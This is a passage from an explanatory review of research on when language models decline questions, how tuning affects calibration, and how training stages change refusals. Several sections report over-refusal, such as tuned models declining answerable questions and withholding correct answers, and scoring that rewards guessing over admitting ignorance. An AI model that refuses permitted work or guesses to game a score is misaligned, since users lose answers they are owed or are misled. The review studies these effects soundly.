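Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with random words. "Triangular" and "Cerulean" drew almost as many refusals, and one model's output described choosing "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". They infer that the presence of an extra option triggers the refusals, whatever the option means. But they still asked the models whether the conclusion was true, false or undetermined (or "uncertain", for FOLIO), and the random word was the only option a model could use to answer "undetermined". The multiple-choice prompts contained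 no such wording, which might partly explain why "Unknown" had so little effect there.

In a logic problem, "Unknown" also means that the facts given don't settle the question, which was false here. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen it, the explanations cited the problem rather than the models' own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Because that is what the option means in this kind of test, these explanations are weak evidence that the models misjudge themselves. The models correctly chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems that really couldn't be settled.

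The exact figures may not apply to the public versions of these models. A partner company ran the models on its own hardware, and Ling and colleagues warn that they performed very differently from the public versions.

### The same option before and after tuning

Ling and colleagues ran the same test on base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. Tuning raised both accuracy and refusals in the two small models, E2B and E4B. In the two large models, the gap in refusals between base and tuned versions nearly closed, because larger tuned models declined less often and larger base models declined more often.

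They summarise the trade with an "abstention tax":

τ = rise in refusal rate from base to tuned ÷ rise in accuracy from base to tuned

On FLD, τ was between 0.8 and 1.5 for the two small models, or roughly one point of extra false refusals for each point of accuracy gained. It fell towards zero for the two large models. In the commercial models, little more than half of the extra refusals replaced right answers. All of them would have to for the refusals to roughly cancel the gain at τ = 1, as Ling and colleagues suggest they do.

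The Gemma pairs can't show which stage of training raised the refusals, so Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, the checkpoint after supervised tuning, and RL-Zero, which Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base weights. They used a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. They measured how much adding the "UNKNOWN" option raised the log-odds of that answer against the two definite answers. Over the last eight layers, the average rise was 13.9 in the supervised checkpoint, 4.7 in the base model and 0.6 in RL-Zero.

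Ling and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning is the main source of the effect. The probability of "UNKNOWN" rose most in the supervised checkpoint when the prompt offered it as an option, but a large rise can also come from a low starting point. A model that follows instructions well will give "UNKNOWN" almost no probability when the prompt permits only two other words, and much more when "UNKNOWN" is added as a third. The models also generated no text in this test, so it doesn't show that the supervised checkpoint declined more problems than the base model. The prompt format differed too, with plain text for the base model and a chat template for the other two.

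### A line that offers "I abstain"

Moon tested 12 checkpoints on factual questions, where a refusal is more clearly an admission of ignorance. The checkpoints were the supervised, preference-optimised and final versions of Olmo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Half of the questions came from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. In the prompt, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated threshold, and that abstaining would earn a score equal to that threshold. In some runs, Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

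With the threshold at 0.75, that line raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With the line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives refusal rates on 500 questions.

| Model | No rule | Rule, 0.5 | Rule, 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line and rule, 0.5 | Line and rule, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, final | 12% | 80% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 98% |
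| Tülu 3 8B, final | 2% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 1% | 5% | 5% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B, final | 5% | 12% | 8% | 48% | 92% | 94% |
| Average of all 12 | 4% | 24% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% |

A model that follows the rule should decline more questions as the threshold rises. Without the extra line, the 12 checkpoints declined an average of 5.5 percentage points less at 0.9 than at 0.5. With the line, they already declined 93% of the questions at 0.5, so their average rate could rise by at most 7 points. Qwen3-14B and three other open models had refusal rates between 38% and 66%, which left much more room for an increase, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

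Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold's value. At a threshold of 0.75, stating the rule as points lost for mistakes gave a refusal rate of 24%, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, with no threshold, gave 55%. The line offering "I abstain" both names a way to decline and limits the reply to a few words, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. But asking only for a short reply lowered refusals to 9%, so the increase probably came from naming a way to decline.

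#### A test of consistency

A model may respond to the threshold on some questions even if the average doesn't show it, so Moon also followed each question across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. If a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of being right, it should answer at 0.5 and 0.75 and decline at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every stricter one, because its chance of being right hasn't changed.

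On average, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions. The three Olmo 3 checkpoints broke it on 30% to 40%. OLMo 2 broke it on less than 3%, but this doesn't show that it followed the rule, since a model that answers nearly everything at every threshold passes the test automatically. Moon also points out that a stricter threshold might itself change how sure a model is of its answer, in which case some of these reversals would be consistent with the rule.

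#### When the prompt supplies the probability

Perhaps the models understand the rule but lack a usable estimate of how likely their answers are to be correct. To check, Moon showed each model its own answers to 50 questions and told it the probability that each was correct. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. If told 70%, for example, it should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9.

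On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The final Olmo 3 model scored highest, at 0.093. It became more likely to answer than to abstain once the stated probability passed 55% under the lowest threshold and 68% under the highest. This 13-point increase was in the right direction but only a third of what the rule required.

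The checkpoints did better when Moon removed the question and described only a quiz and a candidate answer. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with real questions, but its refusals hardly changed with the threshold when it had to judge its own answers. A model can evidently understand the rule in the abstract without applying it to its own answers.

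### Choosing what to decline

The threshold results concern how often the models decline. To judge how well they choose which questions to decline, Moon compared their decisions with P(True). In a new conversation, the model is given the question and its own earlier answer, and asked whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". For each checkpoint, Moon took two equal-sized sets of questions: those it had answered with the "I abstain" line in place, and those with the highest P(True).

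With the line and a threshold of 0.5, the checkpoints answered an average of 37 questions out of 500. When Moon told them never to abstain, they answered those questions correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 47% for all 500. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 89%, on the questions with the highest P(True), but the difference could easily be chance. So these models chose well which questions to answer, but answered far too few. The final Olmo 3 model declined 483 questions at this threshold. When forced to answer them, it was right 32% of the time, so many of the refusals were sensible, but it also withheld roughly 150 correct answers.

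Without the line, the results are less clear. The share of correct answers was on average 6.8 percentage points higher among the questions the models declined than among an equal number with the lowest P(True), which suggests that the models were not fully using what they could tell about their own answers. But the difference ranged from −29 to +19 points across checkpoints, and the average changed to +1.3 or +14.8 depending on how Moon treated questions where a model's answer differed between prompts. Moon regards the comparison more as a warning about measurement than as a finding about the models.

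Declining can also go too far in one model and not far enough in another of similar ability. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same questions with two versions of a passage, one that contained the needed information and one that didn't. The model should answer from the first version and decline with the second. Results for six of the models or settings, averaged over four question sets, were:

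| Model | Answered without the information | Declined despite having it | Right decision both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7% | 8.7% | 45.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 16.9% | 18.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 18.4% | 26.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 41.2% | 6.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% |

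Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B made the right decision on a similar share of the pairs, but Llama's mistakes were mostly answering when it should have declined, and Olmo's were mostly the reverse. Olmo would have looked much better if only unanswerable questions had been counted. Most of the 39 models leaned towards answering, as Llama did. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode made it answer more often, both when it should and when it should not, but did not increase the share of pairs it got right. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show what tuning changed.

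### Calibration before and after tuning

To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. The most obvious candidate is the probability it assigns to its answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

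ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 50% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

Nearly all the base models tested in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. Here, a well-calibrated model is one whose confidence in the meaning of an answer, rather than in its exact words, matches its accuracy. The base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems.

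Tuned models are usually much too confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Pair | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
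| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points in each pair of base and tuned models, while expected calibration error (ECE) grew at least fivefold. The tuned Gemma-3-27B was right slightly less than half the time and had an ECE of 0.48. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%.

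The size of the change varies a lot between studies. Across six other pairs, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that ECE rose by an average of 13 points from the change in weights, while accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Putting the questions in a chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE, and a user of a chat model gets both effects.

Both comparisons use finished releases, but supervised tuning alone can make a model overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes this change in open models tuned on different datasets. Label smoothing trains a model to leave a little probability on tokens other than the one in the example. In models trained on the Tülu 3 supervised data, it reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

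Conversation seems to make the problem worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. This may help explain why the stated confidence of Moon's models was so uninformative. When Moon asked them, right after they answered, how likely the answer was to be right, the Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints gave a probability of 90% or more for at least 84% of their answers. None of the 12 checkpoints was right more than 61% of the time. P(True), which is measured by presenting the answer in a new conversation, was more useful. When one right and one wrong answer were drawn at random, the right one had the higher P(True) 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the checkpoint.

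#### Overconfident but in the right order

A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers well. Suppose a base model has two groups of answers, one right 80% of the time and one right 40% of the time, and assigns them probabilities of 80% and 40%. After tuning, it assigns 98% and 90% to the same groups. With a threshold of 75%, the model would now decline nothing. But the better answers still have the higher probabilities, so a threshold of 95% would separate the two groups as well as before.

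Temperature scaling corrects this kind of error. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. With two options and a constant of 2.66, a probability of 95% becomes 75%.

Moon used this correction to study how preference optimisation affects confidence. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) rose in all four model families between the supervised and preference-optimised checkpoints, by an average of 9.3 points. Accuracy changed by only half a point. The constant needed to correct the probabilities also grew in every family, from 1.49 to 2.66 for OLMo 2. After the correction, calibration error was about the same at both stages, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, so preference optimisation had raised the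 models' confidence without much changing which answers they were more confident in.

### From one training stage to the next

Under Moon's rule at a threshold of 0.75, without the "I abstain" line, preference optimisation made the models answer less often and give fewer wrong answers. If overconfidence controlled refusals, both should have increased. The shares of right and wrong replies below are calculated from each checkpoint's refusal rate and its score under the rule, then rounded. Overconfidence was measured on the multiple-choice questions.

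| Checkpoint | Unanswered | Correct | Wrong | Overconfidence, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, supervised | 48% | 19% | 33% | 18 |
| Olmo 3, preference-optimised | 70% | 15% | 14% | 26 |
| Olmo 3, final | 70% | 17% | 13% | 27 |
| Tülu 3, supervised | 5% | 57% | 38% | 19 |
| Tülu 3, preference-optimised | 6% | 60% | 34% | 25 |
| Tülu 3, final | 5% | 59% | 36% | 27 |
| OLMo 2, supervised | 3% | 50% | 47% | 10 |
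| OLMo 2, preference-optimised | 3% | 53% | 44% | 24 |
| OLMo 2, final | 5% | 51% | 44% | 27 |
| SmolLM3, supervised | 7% | 43% | 50% | 16 |
| SmolLM3, preference-optimised | 12% | 42% | 45% | 25 |
| SmolLM3, final | 10% | 45% | 44% | 23 |

Wrong answers fell from the supervised checkpoint to the preference-optimised one in all four families. In Olmo 3, they fell because the model declined another 22% of the questions. Its correct answers fell by about 4 points and its wrong answers by about 18, a much better result than declining at random would give. SmolLM3 showed a similar but smaller change. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 declined almost no more questions than before, and gave fewer wrong answers because they got more questions right.

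These are net changes, so some questions may have moved the other way. Even after the improvement, all 12 checkpoints scored worse than a model that declined every question would. Moon tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 separately, and it scored better than such a model, at +0.33.

The final stage, which was reinforcement learning for three of the families, changed little. The stages in Moon's study begin after supervised tuning, so they don't show how the base models would have chosen. Most outputs from the one earlier checkpoint, from SmolLM3, reached the length limit.

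### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with questions a model should decline. The questions to decline include the kinds described earlier, such as those with a false premise or a missing detail, and others that depend on outdated information. The main measure is recall, the share of the questions it should decline that a model does decline. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that are right.

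Among 20 leading models, larger ones were little better at declining questions. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of training. Supervised tuning and preference optimisation improved refusals on most kinds of question, though supervised tuning made them worse when the passage supplied with a question lacked a necessary detail. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered recall. The first two stages thus taught Tülu 3 to decline many unanswerable questions, but left it answering about 94% of Moon's factual questions. These results are compatible because a question can reveal a false premise but not a gap in the model's knowledge.

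Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, starting from three Qwen3 base models. They tuned the models on 9,484 worked mathematics solutions, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The table shows recall on AbstentionBench when the prompt didn't mention declining.

| Model | Base | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
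|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.7% | 47.2% | 45.2% |

Supervised tuning raised recall by 8 to 17 points, even though its examples were solutions to answerable problems. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by 2 to 4 points. Precision and refusal rates imply that the base and final models both wrongly declined only 3% to 5% of the answerable questions, so the extra refusals were mostly of questions that had no answer.

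Part of the rise may come from clearer replies. A base model gets no credit if it rambles about a faulty question without plainly declining it, and tuning would fix that without making the model better at detecting the fault. When the prompt told the models to decline unanswerable questions, the base versions reached 55% to 60% recall. With the same prompt, supervised tuning raised recall by 5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. Instructing the base models to decline therefore produced more refusals than tuning them without that instruction.

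The losses from reinforcement learning are small for the Qwen3 models, and each comes from a single training run. The loss was much larger in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose recall fell by 17 points during reinforcement learning. Meta had already tuned this model before Li and colleagues trained it further.

Supervised tuning doesn't always help models recognise unanswerable questions. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which concerns facts that change over time, found that tuning made the model more likely to answer in general. It refused fewer answerable questions, but also fewer unanswerable ones, even though the training data included examples of declining.

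*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reports that reasoning models' internal states carry information about whether a mathematics problem can be solved, even when the reply doesn't mention that it is unsolvable. Those models therefore fail to decline at least partly because they don't turn that information into a refusal.

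## Which parts of the training cause these changes?

Researchers have proposed three main causes. Supervised examples may contain facts the base model doesn't know, which could teach it to assert things without any basis. Examples of refusals may teach a model how to refuse but not when. And scoring that gives no credit for a refusal rewards guessing. A released model's training combines all of these, so the best evidence comes from experiments that train the same starting model several times, changing one part of the training each time.

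### Facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a supervised dataset pairs "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", a fact the base model never learned. Training still raises the probability of "Hubbard County". Since the model has no knowledge to base this answer on, it may learn more generally to answer questions about obscure places by confidently naming a place.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a closed Google base model. They first had to find out which facts it knew. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples, and recorded the most probable answer and 16 sampled answers each time. This sorted the facts into four groups:

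- **Highly known (24%):** the most probable answer was right with every set of examples.
- **Maybe known (23%):** it was right with some sets but not all.
- **Weakly known (17%):** it was never right, but a right answer turned up among the samples.
- **Unknown (36%):** none of the 170 answers was right.

They then tuned the model on question sets of equal size drawn from different groups. The test questions asked about other facts, so a right answer had to come from pretraining. In some runs they stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In others they continued for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training example.

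| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

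Unknown facts did serious damage only in the long runs. The model learned them much more slowly than known ones, so it had learned few of them by the early stopping point. In mixed datasets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference if training stopped early. After 50 passes, a model tuned only on unknown facts gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

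A simple formula fitted the accuracy of all the mixed runs well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Measured accuracy also fell by about 4 points between early stopping and 50 passes.

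The damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data, but it was less than half as large there. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

This experiment isolates the effect of supervised tuning, but it used one closed model and short factual answers. The harm in practice is also likely to be smaller than the figures for 50 passes suggest, since developers with large datasets usually make at most a few passes. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the tuning examples for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining to reduce this risk.

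#### A habit of asserting, or damaged memory?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the test on three open models: Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93% within two passes over the training data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

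Ordinary instruction data lowered accuracy much less. After supervised tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the same model's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. New facts in the training data can reduce the number of correct answers, but the net loss was small with realistic data.

To find out why the model lost facts, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught it which country each was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Teaching the model a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while a million with identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss rose from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 as the names became more like real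 ones. This suggests that the model was not only learning a habit of asserting things, because the form of the names should not affect that habit.

They explain the result with a simplified picture of memory, in which the model links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. Learning a new fact also shifts the answers to other questions:

shift in Milan's score for Greece = learning rate × strength of the push towards Greece × overlap between "Bergadena" and "Milan"

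Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes it slightly more likely to place Milan in Greece. After enough such examples, Greece can become a more likely answer than Italy. The random identifiers overlap little with real cities, so learning about them leaves the model's answer for Milan almost unchanged.

This is good evidence about why correct answers disappear, but weaker evidence about refusals, because all the test questions concerned facts that the model had known. A model could still answer correctly that Milan is in Italy but learn to invent countries for places it has never heard of, and this test would not detect that. The identifiers also look so unlike place names that a model might learn to make up answers only about identifiers.

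According to Gekhman and colleagues' summary of *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024), a tuned model responds to an unknown question by imitating the responses that were paired with unknown examples in its tuning data. If those responses were confident answers, the model will probably give another confident answer, and by the same logic it should decline if they were refusals.

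Developers can also do supervised tuning in ways that avoid most of the loss of facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept 93% of the old ones. With self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot, the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. On the Alpaca data, the models tuned with these two methods had higher factual accuracy than the base model, at 86.0% and 85.2%.

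### Examples that decline

To train a model to decline questions it can't answer, a developer could add questions to the training data with "I don't know" as the response. The model only imitates its examples, so it will decline the right questions only if the developer chooses the examples based on what that model can answer.

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that does this. In the version that teaches outright refusal, it works as follows:

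1. Put every training question to the model before tuning, and compare its answer with the reference answer.
2. Label the question "known" if the model got it right and "unknown" if it did not.
3. Keep the reference answer as the response to each known question, and replace the response to each unknown one with a refusal such as "I do not know the answer."
4. Run ordinary supervised tuning on the resulting pairs.

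In this dataset, whatever internal signal separates questions the model can answer from those it can't also predicts which response comes next. The model can therefore reduce its loss in the last step by using that signal, even without an instruction to draw on its own knowledge. Labels from a different model would weaken this connection, because the two models can answer different questions.

The experiments used three early open base models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. After this tuning, they refused a very high share of unanswerable questions, while the untuned and ordinarily tuned models refused few. The main version of R-Tuning, however, keeps the reference answer for every question and adds a statement of whether the model is sure. This uses all the answers in the dataset, but it also trains the model on unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues later found to be harmful.

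Gekhman and colleagues tested the refusal version by taking a training set in which half the facts were unknown and changing the responses for those facts to "I don't know". The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and answer rates they report.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
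| Ordinary answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Refusals chosen at random would have left accuracy on attempted questions at about 43%. It rose to 61.8%, so the model refused more often on questions it would have got wrong. Among the runs that stopped early, relabelling reduced correct answers by 6.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 34.6. The relabelled model is therefore the better choice for anyone whose threshold, the lowest chance of being right at which they would want an answer, is above about 16% (6.7 / (6.7 + 34.6)).

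The relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was the same after 50 passes as at the early stopping point. With no unknown facts left to memorise, longer training did little harm. This is the clearest evidence that supervised tuning alone can produce useful knowledge refusals, although the questions were short and resembled the training data.

### A reward for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers partly to pretraining and partly to scoring. They argue that the pretraining objective would lead a model to generate errors even if the training text contained none. In one example, they asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

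Later training could teach models to decline such questions, but most tests measure plain accuracy, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than a refusal. A developer who compares checkpoints on these tests will tend to pick the one that guesses more, even without intending to.

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to test this, because the score itself changes the weights. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a tuned release. They applied supervised tuning on about 4,600 examples, some of them refusals with an explanation of what information was missing, and then reinforcement learning. In the second stage, about 30% of the questions had no answer. Declining one of those earned between 0.3 and 1 point, depending on the explanation. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, and they varied the penalty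 for declining.

| Version | Correct, answerable | Wrong, answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| After supervised tuning | 55.4% | 27.3% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Both stages, no penalty | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Both stages, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Both stages, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
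| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The last row matches what the guessing argument predicts. Without unanswerable questions, declining was never rewarded and could lose a point. The model trained this way gave more right answers than any other version and almost never declined. But the refusal examples and the reward for refusing were removed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

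The penalty comparison is easier to interpret because only the scoring changed. Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised false refusals from 20.4% to 36.2% and lowered correct answers by 11 points. The larger penalty did slightly better than the smaller one on both kinds of question, an odd result that may be due to chance.

Even a small reward for refusing can accompany a large change in a model's answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer to a short question, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, refusing scores better on average than answering only when the chance of being right is below 10%. With the training method they preferred, wrong answers from Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and right answers rose from 33.7%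 to 45.4%. The other model they trained, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, first learned to refuse. Its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy began to rise only afterwards.

#### What scoring doesn't explain

The BLOOM pairs went from non-answers to wrong answers with supervised tuning alone, which contains no scores. Test scores can influence that stage only through the developers' choice of data and checkpoint. Reinforcement learning also made little difference to the shares of right and wrong answers in Moon's checkpoints, although it rewarded correct answers in at least some of those families. Scoring therefore can't be the only cause of guessing, though it may well explain why developers have been slow to remove it.

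*Abstain-R1* also cites an alternative explanation by Guo and Li (2026), who attribute confident errors to the pressure on a model to store facts in as little space as possible. If they are right, better scoring would help a model decline to answer but would not remove the underlying errors. The two explanations are compatible, since Kalai and colleagues also expect pretraining to produce errors regardless of how answers are scored.

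Supervised tuning could also lead to wrong answers because it shows the model only responses to imitate. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on up to 6,615 science questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 60.0% to 66.3%. The right answers became more probable, but the probability of plausible wrong answers hardly fell.

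They then tuned a second copy of the model on wrong answers, and scored each option by comparing the two copies:

score = log-probability under the copy tuned on right answers − log-probability under the copy tuned on wrong answers

Choosing the option with the highest score gave 81.2% accuracy. Training on a few hundred wrong answers produced most of the gain. That is too few to have taught the model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret infer that the base model already had the knowledge. Some of the improvement may have come from the second copy learning how test writers phrase wrong options, but accuracy still reached about 70% when its training answers came from an unrelated test.

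This result may explain why wrong answers fell between the supervised and preference-optimised checkpoints in all four of Moon's model families. Preference optimisation is the first stage in those recipes that makes particular responses less likely. But the combined system can't easily write text, so the result doesn't show that wrong examples would reduce false statements in conversation.

### What training to decline costs

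*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured the downside of extra refusals on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. An archived copy of the game's wiki contains answers to 700 of them. The other 300 are about features, such as copper horse armour, that the wiki described only after the archive's cut-off date. Software gave each model the five most relevant passages from the archive, and the model could also use its own knowledge. A reply that denied that the new feature existed did not count as a correct refusal.

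The three models, Trust-Align 3B, Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1, all started from tuned Qwen2.5 releases. The two Trust-Align models were then trained with preference optimisation to answer only from the supplied documents and otherwise decline. In the table, attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Correct refusals | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
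|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The Trust-Align models declined more than half of the answerable questions and lost more than half of their answer accuracy. The refusals were also poorly targeted, since the untuned 3B model scored 43.2% on the questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its 49.1% on all the answerable questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 50.3% to 52.2% after the training. By contrast, it rose by almost 19 points when Gekhman and colleagues matched the refusals to their model's knowledge.

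Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals are partly due to a mismatch between the training and the test. Trust-Align teaches a model to decline when the documents don't contain the answer, even if the model knows it. But for 91% of the answerable questions, the five supplied passages included the one the question was based on, so missing passages can explain only a small part of the refusals.

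Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy, but its training also caused less of the change than the table suggests. It uses its own prompt template, which explicitly asks for "I don't know" when a question can't be answered. With that template, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones even before this training. The template therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained in correct refusals, and for most of the fall in attempts. The training added the other 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points.

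Liang and colleagues had found a similar result on their own test. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised correct refusals by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 9.4% to 59.2%, more than supervised tuning initially achieved. False refusals also rose, from 18.8% to 23.2%. Supervised tuning on many more examples raised correct refusals to 78.4%, but correct answers fell to 47.1%, slightly below their level before tuning.

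In the DeclineCraft results, the Trust-Align comparison measures the effect of preference optimisation, and the Abstain-R1 comparison combines supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and a new prompt. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of supervised tuning.

### Refusals that depend on an instruction

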